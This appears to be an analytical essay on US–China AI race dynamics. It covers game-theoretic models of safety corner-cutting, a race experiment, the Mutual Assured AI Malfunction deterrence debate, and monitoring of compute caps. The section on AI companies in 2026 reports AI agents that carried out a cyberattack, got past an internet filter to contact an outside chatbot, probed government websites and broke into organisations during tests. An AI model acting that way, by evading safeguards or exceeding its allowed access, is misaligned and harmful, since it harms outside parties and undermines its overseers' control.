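Risk is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. No government is likely to be that ignorant, so the last two columns are the more practical ones to compare. Letting each side see the other's capability raises the risk when enmity is at its maximum and skill matters a lot, but reduces it in the other two rows. The effect varies because a team cuts corners on safety when it knows its rival is close behind, but can be more cautious when it knows it is far ahead.

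Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version luck plays a part, and the probability that a state wins is

1/(1 + exp(−m × L))

where L is its lead in performance, after subtracting what it spends on safety, and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% of the time if m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety buys a much better chance of winning. Knowing both capabilities makes the race safer than knowing only one's own, except when decisiveness is high.

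How much the US lead encourages caution may therefore depend on how a small advantage in models would become military domination, a question Bauschard raises. If a six-month lead would make little military difference, both governments can know about the gap without much temptation to close or defend it recklessly. But a published estimate that the lead had shrunk to four months could be dangerous if six months would be militarily decisive.

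In an extension of the model where the loser's conduct also affects safety, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous as the eventual loser contributes more to the risk relative to the winner. The loser's precautions protect everyone, but the loser gets only part of the benefit, so it takes too few of them. A leader's caution then does less to reduce the risk, as in Gan's simulations when the follower's systems caused most of the harm.

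### A follower that won't give up

In the basic model by Armstrong and colleagues, the follower accepts defeat when the gap is large enough. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, examines when the follower would gamble instead. In its model, two states gain knowledge of a technology at random, moving from level 1 to level 3. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. A state at level 3 can use the technology without risk, which gives states below that level a reason to wait.

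If enmity is moderate, or the follower is too weak to have much chance of winning, the follower doesn't deploy a risky version of its technology unless it catches up. An uneven race is then safer than a close one. But if enmity is high and the follower's technology is fairly effective, the follower takes more risks while it is behind and becomes more careful once it draws level. It may also push the leader to take greater risks. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level won't cheat if they are likely to be caught, and those far behind have given up. A runner slightly behind is more worrying, because they can win only by taking a shortcut.

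China is only months behind, so it looks more like a rival that might gamble to win than one that has given up. Whether its government would gamble depends on how it views an American victory, which benchmarks don't measure.

The leader isn't always cautious in this model either. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful version they can, whether ahead or behind, if each deployment carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the follower holds back while it is behind. The leader also waits only when the risk is above 20%. Making the technology somewhat safer could therefore increase the total risk, because states that had been holding back would start to deploy it. Where the model has more than one equilibrium, *Safety Not Guaranteed* reports the least dangerous one, so these results are best cases.

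### A leader that can slow down and start again

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the leader more freedom, and models when companies would slow down out of self-interest. Two companies each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1, and can change it at any time. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the companies' full speed. The threshold represents the progress of alignment research or of the institutions that have to cope with AI.

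A disaster can happen only while the more capable company is above the threshold. It can then happen at any moment, and the hazard stays the same or grows as that company moves further above the threshold. A disaster ends both companies' profits, whoever caused it. Until then, each company's profit rises at a rate of α with its own capability and falls at a rate of β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both earn more if they advance together.

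The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both companies always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a company that is behind still races until it draws level, but the leader chooses when to pause and wait for safety or its rival to catch up. It may go some way above the threshold first. Once the companies are level and on the threshold, both advance at speed g and the danger disappears. By pausing, the leader gives up its lead and allows capability parity, expecting that its rival will then slow down too.

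Which pattern can last depends on the effective hazard λ. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the real, changing hazard. Theorem 1 of the paper divides the possibilities into three regions:

- If λ < (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and companies that start level on the threshold won't pace forever.
- If (1 − g)(α − β) ≤ λ ≤ (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
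- If λ > (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The factor 1 − g is the extra speed that a company gains by racing instead of following the threshold. When both companies slow down, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because it loses the gain from its own progress but suffers less harm from its rival's progress. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up the full (1 − g)α. In the middle region, the danger justifies slowing down together but not alone.

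In the middle region, the choice can be close. For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is on the safety threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. If it expects the rival never to slow, it races from the start, because that earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3396 for slowing until the rival draws level and then racing again.

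If the rival would slow down once it caught up, the same formulas give the leader 0.3699 for slowing down immediately. The next table extends the calculation to larger leads.

| Leader's lead | Race from the start | Slow, and the rival slows once level | Slow, but the rival never slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3448 | 0.3699 | 0.3396 |
| 0.2 | 0.3448 | 0.3534 | 0.3368 |
| 0.4 | 0.3448 | 0.3394 | 0.3344 |

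A larger lead makes slowing down less attractive to the leader. With a lead of 0.4, the leader does better by racing than by slowing at once, even if it trusts its rival completely. The rival takes four times as long to catch up as it would with a lead of 0.1, and the leader has to give up growth until joint pacing begins. Fudenberg and Koh use the same logic to explain why the follower races. If the follower slowed, the gap would be wider and the leader would have less reason to wait.

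Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because in their model the race ends when someone wins, so a leader with a larger gap can be more careful and still win. In the newer model, the leader benefits every month it stays ahead, and the follower can't win outright by taking less care. A government might therefore become more cautious as its lead grew if it saw advanced AI as a single decisive prize, but it might not want to give up a lead that benefited it every month.

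Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that remember how their rival behaved. If the danger is low enough for mutual racing to be a credible threat, and both companies prefer pacing to racing, they can pace forever, because each knows that a breach would start an endless race. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain, while hidden progress can make it harder. But when the danger is low and the companies care enough about near-term profits, they race in every equilibrium that starts with both at the threshold.

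The model describes companies that maximise profit, and the paper suggests only that its results might apply to competition between the United States and China. A government might count the lives lost in a disaster as well as the lost income, which by the paper's reasoning would make pacing easier to support. But governments may also care more than companies about relative power. If a rival's gain hurts a government almost as much as its own gain helps, β is close to α and the first cutoff falls towards zero, while the second stays where it is. Both racing and pacing would then be possible over a wide range of dangers, and the outcome would depend on what each government expected of the other.

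### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 471 participants, recruited online, race in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5, and Unsafe also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

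The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, far more than the 0.6 to 2.4 units available each round. But a winner could lose everything to a setback. The probability of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds faced a 10% risk of a setback, and that one choice was enough to beat an opponent who always played Safe.

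The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices, and it didn't. The researchers later added a group with a 10% maximum risk, but the paper reports its results inconsistently. According to one caption, people played Unsafe more often at 60% and 90% than at 10%, while the regression estimates suggest they played it less often.

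The results about race position come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The opponent's previous choice mattered most. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round and faced an average gap, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in that round. The researchers also concluded that players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead.

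That second finding is fragile. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The p-value was 0.048, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 5% of the time if position had no effect. The p-value rose to 0.113 when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. The original estimates also imply the opposite effect after a round in which both players chose Unsafe, when those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. In simpler analyses that averaged over these situations, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play, but the association was not significant at the usual 5% level.

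Winners also played Unsafe more often on average than losers did. The rules make this unavoidable, because both players start level and make the same number of moves, so a player can only get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often. The experiment therefore can't easily separate the effect of being ahead from a player's willingness to take risks. The American lead in AI comes partly from having more chips, a kind of advantage that no player in the experiment had.

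Players who were behind also had little to lose by choosing Unsafe, because the setback could affect only those who won or tied. In the models, a disaster harms both sides, so even a losing country has a reason to be careful. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their game includes private risk but not harm to others.

The best-supported finding is that caution depended on what the other player did. The researchers reproduced the broad pattern of play in a simulation where some players copied their opponent's last move, starting with either Safe or Unsafe. When the maximum risk was 90%, starting with Safe and then copying was the only equilibrium among the simulation's four strategies. This fits the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader slows down only if it expects its rival to slow down in response.

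### What AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed this policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to the reasoning of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a company with little or no lead can't take many precautions without falling behind. But a promise to pause when ahead doesn't show that the company would do so. The policy also lets Anthropic decide what counts as a significant lead.

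The pauses that year followed incidents. In July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It later paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

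In September OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed the decision to an agent that had got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to the actions of its own systems.

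Anthropic paused part of its work during a close race, although it had made its promise to pause conditional on having a lead. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, reported that the company had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

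OpenAI didn't have a comfortable lead either. In early September, its GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were level on Artificial Analysis's index. Anthropic released the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI's wider pause became public within days. This is evidence that a company doesn't have to be well ahead to pause.

Evidence of danger seems to explain these pauses better than race position does. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, an incident could raise a company's estimate of the hazard enough to make slowing down worthwhile even if a rival kept racing. It could also have given the company ordinary business reasons to pause, such as worried customers and the risk of lawsuits or regulation. The record doesn't show how much each motive mattered. It covers a few months and two companies, both with strong competitors, so it can't show whether a company with a much larger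 lead would have stopped sooner or for longer.

### From companies to states

Judging by the company record, an organisation can halt valuable work in a close race, at least for a few weeks. But while OpenAI held back, Anthropic kept releasing stronger models, so the American frontier continued to advance. A government could use the law to make all its companies pause together, but no authority could make the rival government stop too.

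Companies and governments also face different stakes. A company that falls behind may lose customers and investors, while a government may fear losing a war. That fear would raise the enmity in the older models and might keep a government racing despite incidents that would lead a company to stop. But a government is responsible for the whole population that a disaster would harm, and it can survive a loss of market share that would ruin a company. Overall, these differences could make a government either more or less cautious than a company.

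The United States is ahead, but its conduct gives little sign that a lead makes a government cautious. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's claim that the United States is "leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". They also note that his administration is determined to dismantle what it considers unnecessary barriers to winning. This is evidence from one administration, and another might use the same lead differently. Rendall and colleagues doubt, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did earlier, that China is racing yet to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, China doesn't behave like the follower in Gan's simulations or in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which races whenever it is behind.

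States have raced to develop dangerous technology even while they were ahead. During the Second World War, the United States was well ahead of Germany in building an atomic bomb but didn't know it. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Manhattan Project scientists cited Germany's potential to catch up as a reason to put performance before safety. Soviet biological weapons researchers said the same about the United States. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to take up atomic research, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

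Better information might have allowed more caution, but the American programme continued even after that information arrived. Germany, the rival that had started the race, surrendered in May 1945, but the United States was still at war with Japan and had a new use for the bomb. It tested its first bomb in July. The physicist Edward Teller had earlier feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The project's calculations showed this to be very unlikely, though he and some colleagues remained worried until after the test.

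## How the threat of sabotage could deter a bid for dominance

If a lead doesn't reliably make the leading country cautious, its rival may look for a way to hold it back. Country B can't outbuild Country A, but it may be able to damage A's data centres. Threatening to do so could deter A from sprinting ahead, or it could lead to war.

### Why a follower might strike

War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful settlement should leave both better off than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why states sometimes fail to reach one, as Powell recounts in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. Researchers have concentrated on two answers. States may hide how strong or determined they are, or one of them may be unable to promise convincingly that it will keep to the settlement later, which political scientists call a commitment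 problem.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explained how a shift in power can create a commitment problem that leads to war. A state that is strong now but expects to weaken wants its rival to promise it good treatment later, but the rival will be tempted to break that promise once it is stronger. If the shift is large and fast enough, nothing the rival can offer in the meantime makes up for this, so the first state fights while it still can.

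A follower in AI has less capable systems but can still disable the leader's projects, which may give it some leverage for now. It would lose that leverage if the leader's next systems made its data centres too hard to attack.

Suppose that A and B are dividing benefits worth 100 units a year for ten years. If they fought now, the war would destroy a tenth of the total, and B could expect 40% of the rest, or 360 units, while A could expect 540. Both would do better with a peaceful division of 600 for A and 400 for B. But suppose that A's new AI systems would reduce the share B could win from 40% to 5% within a year. From then on, A would have no reason to give B more than B could get by fighting, which is about 40 units over the remaining nine years. Even if A gave B all 100 units in the first year, B would end up with about 140, less than the 360 it could expect from fighting now.

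If the share B could win fell by only five points a year, A could keep the peace. After one year, B could still expect about 283 units from fighting, so A would need to give B about 77 of the first year's 100 to make waiting as good as war. The danger comes from a large, sudden loss of power, and a country can be behind for a long time without facing one.

Even a small lag in AI could lead to a sudden loss. Progress accelerates in Gan's model, so a follower three months behind the leader on the same path would be only about halfway up the capability index when the leader reached the top.

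Most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make, according to Monteiro in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, a summary of his work with Alexandre Debs. If rivals could see such an investment perfectly, the state wouldn't make it, because it would know that they would attack to stop it. Preventive war over an investment therefore requires uncertainty about whether the state is making it. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. The Bush administration mistakenly believed that Iraq had a nuclear programme.

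A sprint towards much more capable AI would also be an investment, so by this reasoning the threat of an attack should prevent a sprint that everyone could see. It might not prevent a hidden one, and a false suspicion could lead to an attack on a country that wasn't sprinting.

Powell had earlier examined whether equality or a clear lead makes war less likely, in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996). Some scholars thought equality was safer because neither side could count on winning. Others thought a clear lead was safer because the weaker side wouldn't dare fight and the stronger side wouldn't need to. In Powell's model, two states bargain over a division of benefits, and either can stop bargaining and fight. War is least likely when the existing division is close to the one that fighting would produce. Two equally strong states that divide the benefits 80 to 20 are therefore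 more likely to go to war than two unequal states whose 80–20 division reflects their strength.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It argues that a basic form of MAIM already exists, because powerful states can sabotage a rival's AI project and would do so if they thought it threatened their survival. If every government understands this, none should expect to complete a bid for dominance.

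On their account, a rival could fear that the leader will lose control of its AI, which could harm everyone, or that it will keep control and use the AI to dominate other countries. Safety work by the leader reduces only the danger of losing control. If Country A used its lead to make a superintelligence reliably obedient, Country B would have less reason to fear an accident but might have more reason to fear domination by A.

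The clearest trigger for sabotage is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. A country that tried this might soon be too far ahead for anyone to resist.

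Rivals could escalate in steps. They would begin by spying on the project and could then secretly sabotage it, so that training produced a disappointing system. If that failed, they could turn to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities.

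The threat of sabotage can deter a bid for dominance only if a rival can detect the bid and disable it in time, and the leader believes the rival would do so. The leader must also believe that the rival will leave the leader's ordinary AI services alone, since otherwise the leader gains little by holding back.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to keep these conditions in place:

- Each side would explain in advance which projects it would attack and how its response would escalate.
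- Inspectors, or AI systems that report only whether a site complies, would help to distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services.
- Companies would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- Governments would keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states, which might not respond to deterrence.
- Both sides would agree not to fortify their data centres.

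The agreement on fortification would follow the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Fortification would also be slow and expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

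They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope it will give governments time to build trust and inspection systems, and eventually to develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision, with an agreement to share the benefits.

### Vulnerability without parity

B could deter A by threatening to sabotage A's AI projects, even if B's own AI were less capable. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) also requires A to be able to sabotage B's projects, because B might otherwise attempt its own recursion, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems.

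Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to remain competitive by making AI chips at home, attracting foreign AI scientists and adopting AI in their armed forces, but they don't propose equal compute or capability. They say the West has a decisive advantage in AI chips and worry that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the best chips come from, could reverse it.

They also write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". This is hard to reconcile with their wish to preserve the chip advantage, since more chips could make it easier to open a large capability gap. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, someone writing as one of the paper's authors offers an explanation, arguing that the danger to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, not from the rival's capabilities in themselves. If both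 countries were confident that the gap would stay small, they would have less reason to sabotage each other. So MAIM can work without parity, but a smaller gap makes it less likely that anyone will carry out the threat.

The plan conflicts more directly with the case for a lead over security. AI Futures Project wants American companies to keep out state-backed thieves. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security strong enough to stop well-financed terrorists but not the most capable states. Better protection would also make spying and sabotage harder. The comment's writer counts the theft of a trained model as sabotage because it narrows the gap. A leader therefore can't fully protect its lead and also leave its rival confident that it could stop the leader.

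In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, similarly notes that a country can't maximise both the protection that discourages attacks and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals. He also thinks the United States would find it hard to make its AI industry vulnerable on purpose, because several private companies own it and it has many duplicate parts.

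### Whether rivals would notice a bid in time

A government can count chips and data centres more easily than it can judge what researchers have discovered. This is the centre of Jason Ross Arnold's criticism in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He notes that DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed relatively little compute, surprised senior American policymakers. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report it, or from one of many laboratories spread across many sites. The spying itself could raise tensions, since an agent who can monitor a project may also be able to steal from it.

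Arnold worries that a government might miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project, such as a new national cloud service that needed a lot of chips. If missing a real bid would mean permanent domination, leaders might prefer to attack on weak evidence. Their rivals would know this and might decide to attack first.

When bids for dominance are rare, even a fairly accurate warning system could easily raise more false alarms than real ones. In an invented example, a country examines 200 large foreign AI projects over several years, and 10 of them are bids for dominance. Its intelligence services identify 9 of the 10 but also raise the alarm over a tenth of the other 190. That makes 28 alarms, of which 19 are false.

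In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, because governments would spy on each other and might panic even if no one had proposed MAIM. They argue that inspections would at least give governments better information. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

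This is a good argument for inspections but a weaker one for announcing a policy of sabotage before they exist, because the policy could make governments more willing to act on a false alarm.

### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would be reliable enough to deter a determined leader. The leader could rebuild a damaged data centre, move its training elsewhere or spread the work over many sites. It could also deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. They note that the Trump administration said in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

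Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to such doubts by pointing out that frontier training requires a few enormous data centres, that most laboratories have poor security and that the chip supply chain is fragile. The two sides may have different goals in mind, as stopping one training run is much easier than crippling a country's whole AI industry. But if the leader can easily restart the run elsewhere, the saboteur has to damage more of the industry, and Mazarr's objection becomes stronger.

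Even a reliable threat might not persuade the leader to stop. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country loses its project whether it gives in or its rivals sabotage it. If the two losses are about equal, the country may as well keep going, since it might succeed.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even then. A government determined to continue would have to spend money on defences that it could have spent on research. If rivals threatened only the riskiest methods, it might choose safer ones. If it refused to negotiate after several warnings, its intentions would be clear.

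How much the threat deters also depends on what else the leader could lose. A country that avoids a recursion keeps data centres that earn money from customers, and it would lose far more from an attack that disabled them than from one failed training run. Threatening a more destructive attack should therefore deter better, but carrying it out would be more likely to start a war.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

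MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the basis of nuclear deterrence in the Cold War. The two differ in important ways.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| When the other side responds | After the attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
| What it has to know | That an attack has begun and who launched it | What its rival is building and how far along it is |
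| What has to remain possible | Retaliation after a first strike | Sabotage before the rival can block it |

Mazarr thinks these differences make MAIM dangerous. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas a government enforcing MAIM has to strike first. The leader also has a reason to hurry, because a finished superintelligence might be able to prevent the attack. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

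Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence and say they used the comparison only to help explain it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage can deter a project without any retaliation afterwards, and even if nobody knows who did it. They also reject Rehman and colleagues' charge that the threat is "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the country seeking total dominance is the aggressor and its rivals are defending themselves.

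Defenders of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) have an answer to the complaint that it fails to meet the conditions for nuclear deterrence, but their answer doesn't remove the pressure on both sides to act early. Iran is also a poor guide to relations between the United States and China, because it has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Where to draw the line

*Refining MAIM* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, though its author, David Abecassis, gives only his own view. He says the case for forcible enforcement assumes that other countries can detect when AI progress crosses some line and interrupt it before anyone builds smarter-than-human systems. A recursion may come too late to serve as that line. According to Hendrycks and Khoja's summary of his argument, it might finish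 in days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond.

Wildeford and Delaney add that the leader could approach any red line in small steps. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but each improvement in an AI system may look too minor to justify an attack, even if many of them together would produce superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments could agree on earlier lines once they had inspections. They also argue that a threat doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The generals haven't said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold.

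The cyber example is less helpful than it looks because its vague threat concerns an event everyone would notice, a cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid. Companies can automate AI research gradually. A laboratory could leave nearly all of the work to AI systems and still deny that the research was fully autonomous, because a few people approved the results. Rivals would then have to decide how much human involvement was enough, and they might disagree with the laboratory about how much there was.

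### Whether the follower needs to be afraid

A follower has much less reason to strike if it can survive falling behind. Fearon argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that advanced AI is unlikely to overcome nuclear deterrence. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Building a perfect missile defence would be even harder, and an enemy could get around it by smuggling a bomb into the country.

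Fearon points to North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with those of its main adversaries but whose nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. In the worked example, B's nuclear weapons might keep the share it could win above 5% after A's breakthrough. A smaller fall in that share would make a peaceful settlement easier.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with superintelligence might be able to undermine nuclear deterrence. Nobody can know in advance whether it could, but Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe. A government might attack because it expects to lose its nuclear deterrent, even if it is wrong. Chinese leaders may not have this fear. Mueller suggests that they might be content to let the United States go first, copy what works and try to use it better. Mazarr says that most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition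 with no approaching moment of defeat.

After Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, Mazarr made his own proposal, which assumes that AI will improve gradually and unevenly. Each country would promise not to attack the other's AI projects. The United States would also disperse and protect its data centres and keep up with its rivals in AI, so that it never felt desperate enough to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making the AI industry more resilient. Both plans are nearly the opposite of MAIM, whose supporters want data centres to remain exposed to attack.

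The choice between these approaches depends largely on how fast power would shift. If the shift is gradual, a follower has time to adapt, and resilience could calm both sides. If it is sudden, a leader that had protected its data centres would have removed the follower's best means of stopping it. The follower could then rely only on the leader's promise to behave well, and Powell expects a newly dominant state to break such promises.

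### What an agreed cap would change

An agreed cap would remove some of the guesswork from MAIM. If both countries had to declare their large data centres, an undeclared one would be a violation whatever its purpose. In the earlier example, suppose inspections reduced the rate of false alarms from one in ten to one in a hundred. The intelligence services would still detect 9 real bids but raise about 2 false alarms instead of 19.

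The cap would also make the red line clear. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments now regard AI training as normal and an attack on a data centre as outrageous. A leader that had signed a treaty prohibiting a project would find it harder to present that project as ordinary business. Abecassis later co-wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* with Scher and other colleagues. Their draft agreement would put the line much earlier than a recursion, by halting dangerous advances in AI altogether.

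In return, the threat of sabotage could help enforce the cap. Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to cheat on a treaty backed by neither inspections nor the threat of force. Debs and Monteiro's result gives some support to combining a cap with the threat of sabotage, since a government has good reason to avoid a visible violation that would bring an attack.

A limit on compute might not stop Country A from starting a recursion on the ten million chips that a freeze allowed it to keep. To prevent this, an agreement would have to restrict how the countries used their chips as well as how many they had. Inspectors would then need to see what was happening inside the data centres, which is much more intrusive than counting them.

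Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, argues that the most dangerous period comes before advanced AI arrives, when governments can't tell how capable their rivals are, and that faster and more open development could shorten it. A cap could lengthen this period if it were poorly inspected, though good inspections would reduce the uncertainty from month to month.

Even with good inspections, a large permitted lead could leave B afraid. Under a freeze, A would keep five times as many chips as B and could later withdraw from the agreement. B would have to decide whether to trust A to respect the cap at a time when B might no longer be able to stop it. A cap that slowed A's progress would make that decision less urgent, because B would lose power more gradually. But B would still need to know how quickly A could turn its extra chips into a decisive advantage after withdrawing.

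Powell's 1996 result suggests that chip counts are a poor measure of what B would accept. B has only a sixth of the two countries' combined chips, but its ability to disable A's projects also gives it power. If sabotage is easy, B can demand more than a freeze would give it, but if A's data centres are well protected, A may see no reason to accept an equal ceiling.

The balance could also change after both sides had signed. If A accepted a freeze and then began moving its data centres underground, it would stay within its chip limit while removing B's ability to respond. B might then attack before A finished building. A cap that relied on mutual vulnerability would therefore need to limit fortification as well as chips.

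## How much warning each side has if the other breaks out

A breakout is a secret or sudden advance beyond what an agreement allows. The other government's response window is the time it has to detect and answer the breakout before that advance becomes decisive.

Suppose Country A and Country B have agreed to stop improving their AI systems, and B secretly carries on. If A was six months ahead when they stopped, B must first close that gap, which gives A some time to notice. If the two countries were level, B takes the lead as soon as its secret work produces any improvement. This danger arises only with parity under a cap, and how serious it is depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If a month's lead would let B dominate A, inspectors could hardly detect the work in time. If B needed a year's lead, A would have most of that year to find out.

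### What a government gains by cheating

Besides simulating a leader's pause, Gan built a separate model of when an agreement between two such countries could hold. Each government chooses to comply or to advance in secret. He values a country's survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and assumes the countries share control equally unless one breaks out successfully. He subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff for developing AI and 0.2 for pausing. The table shows what a country can expect from each outcome.

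| Outcome for the country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply (C) | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time (T) | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out (S) | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better by cheating, whether its rival complies (3.2 instead of 2.5) or cheats (1.0 instead of 0.6). So without monitoring, both cheat and get 1.0 each, although they would each get 2.5 if both complied.

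Monitoring makes cheating riskier. If inspectors catch B in time, A restarts its own programme, and B gets the 1.0 payoff of an ordinary race instead of the 3.2 payoff of a successful breakout.

### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Let m be the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make if a country were cheating, and let w be the response window in months. The chance that they catch the cheat within the window is

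1 − e^(−mw)

A government has no reason to cheat as long as the gamble is worth no more than complying:

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C

With Gan's payoffs, cheating and complying have the same expected payoff when inspectors have a 32% chance of catching the cheat in time. Deterrence therefore requires mw to be at least ln[(T − R)/(C − R)], which is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. If the response window is 12 months, m has to be at least 0.032 per month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to catch a cheat, but they would still deter one because a cheat who is caught loses so much.

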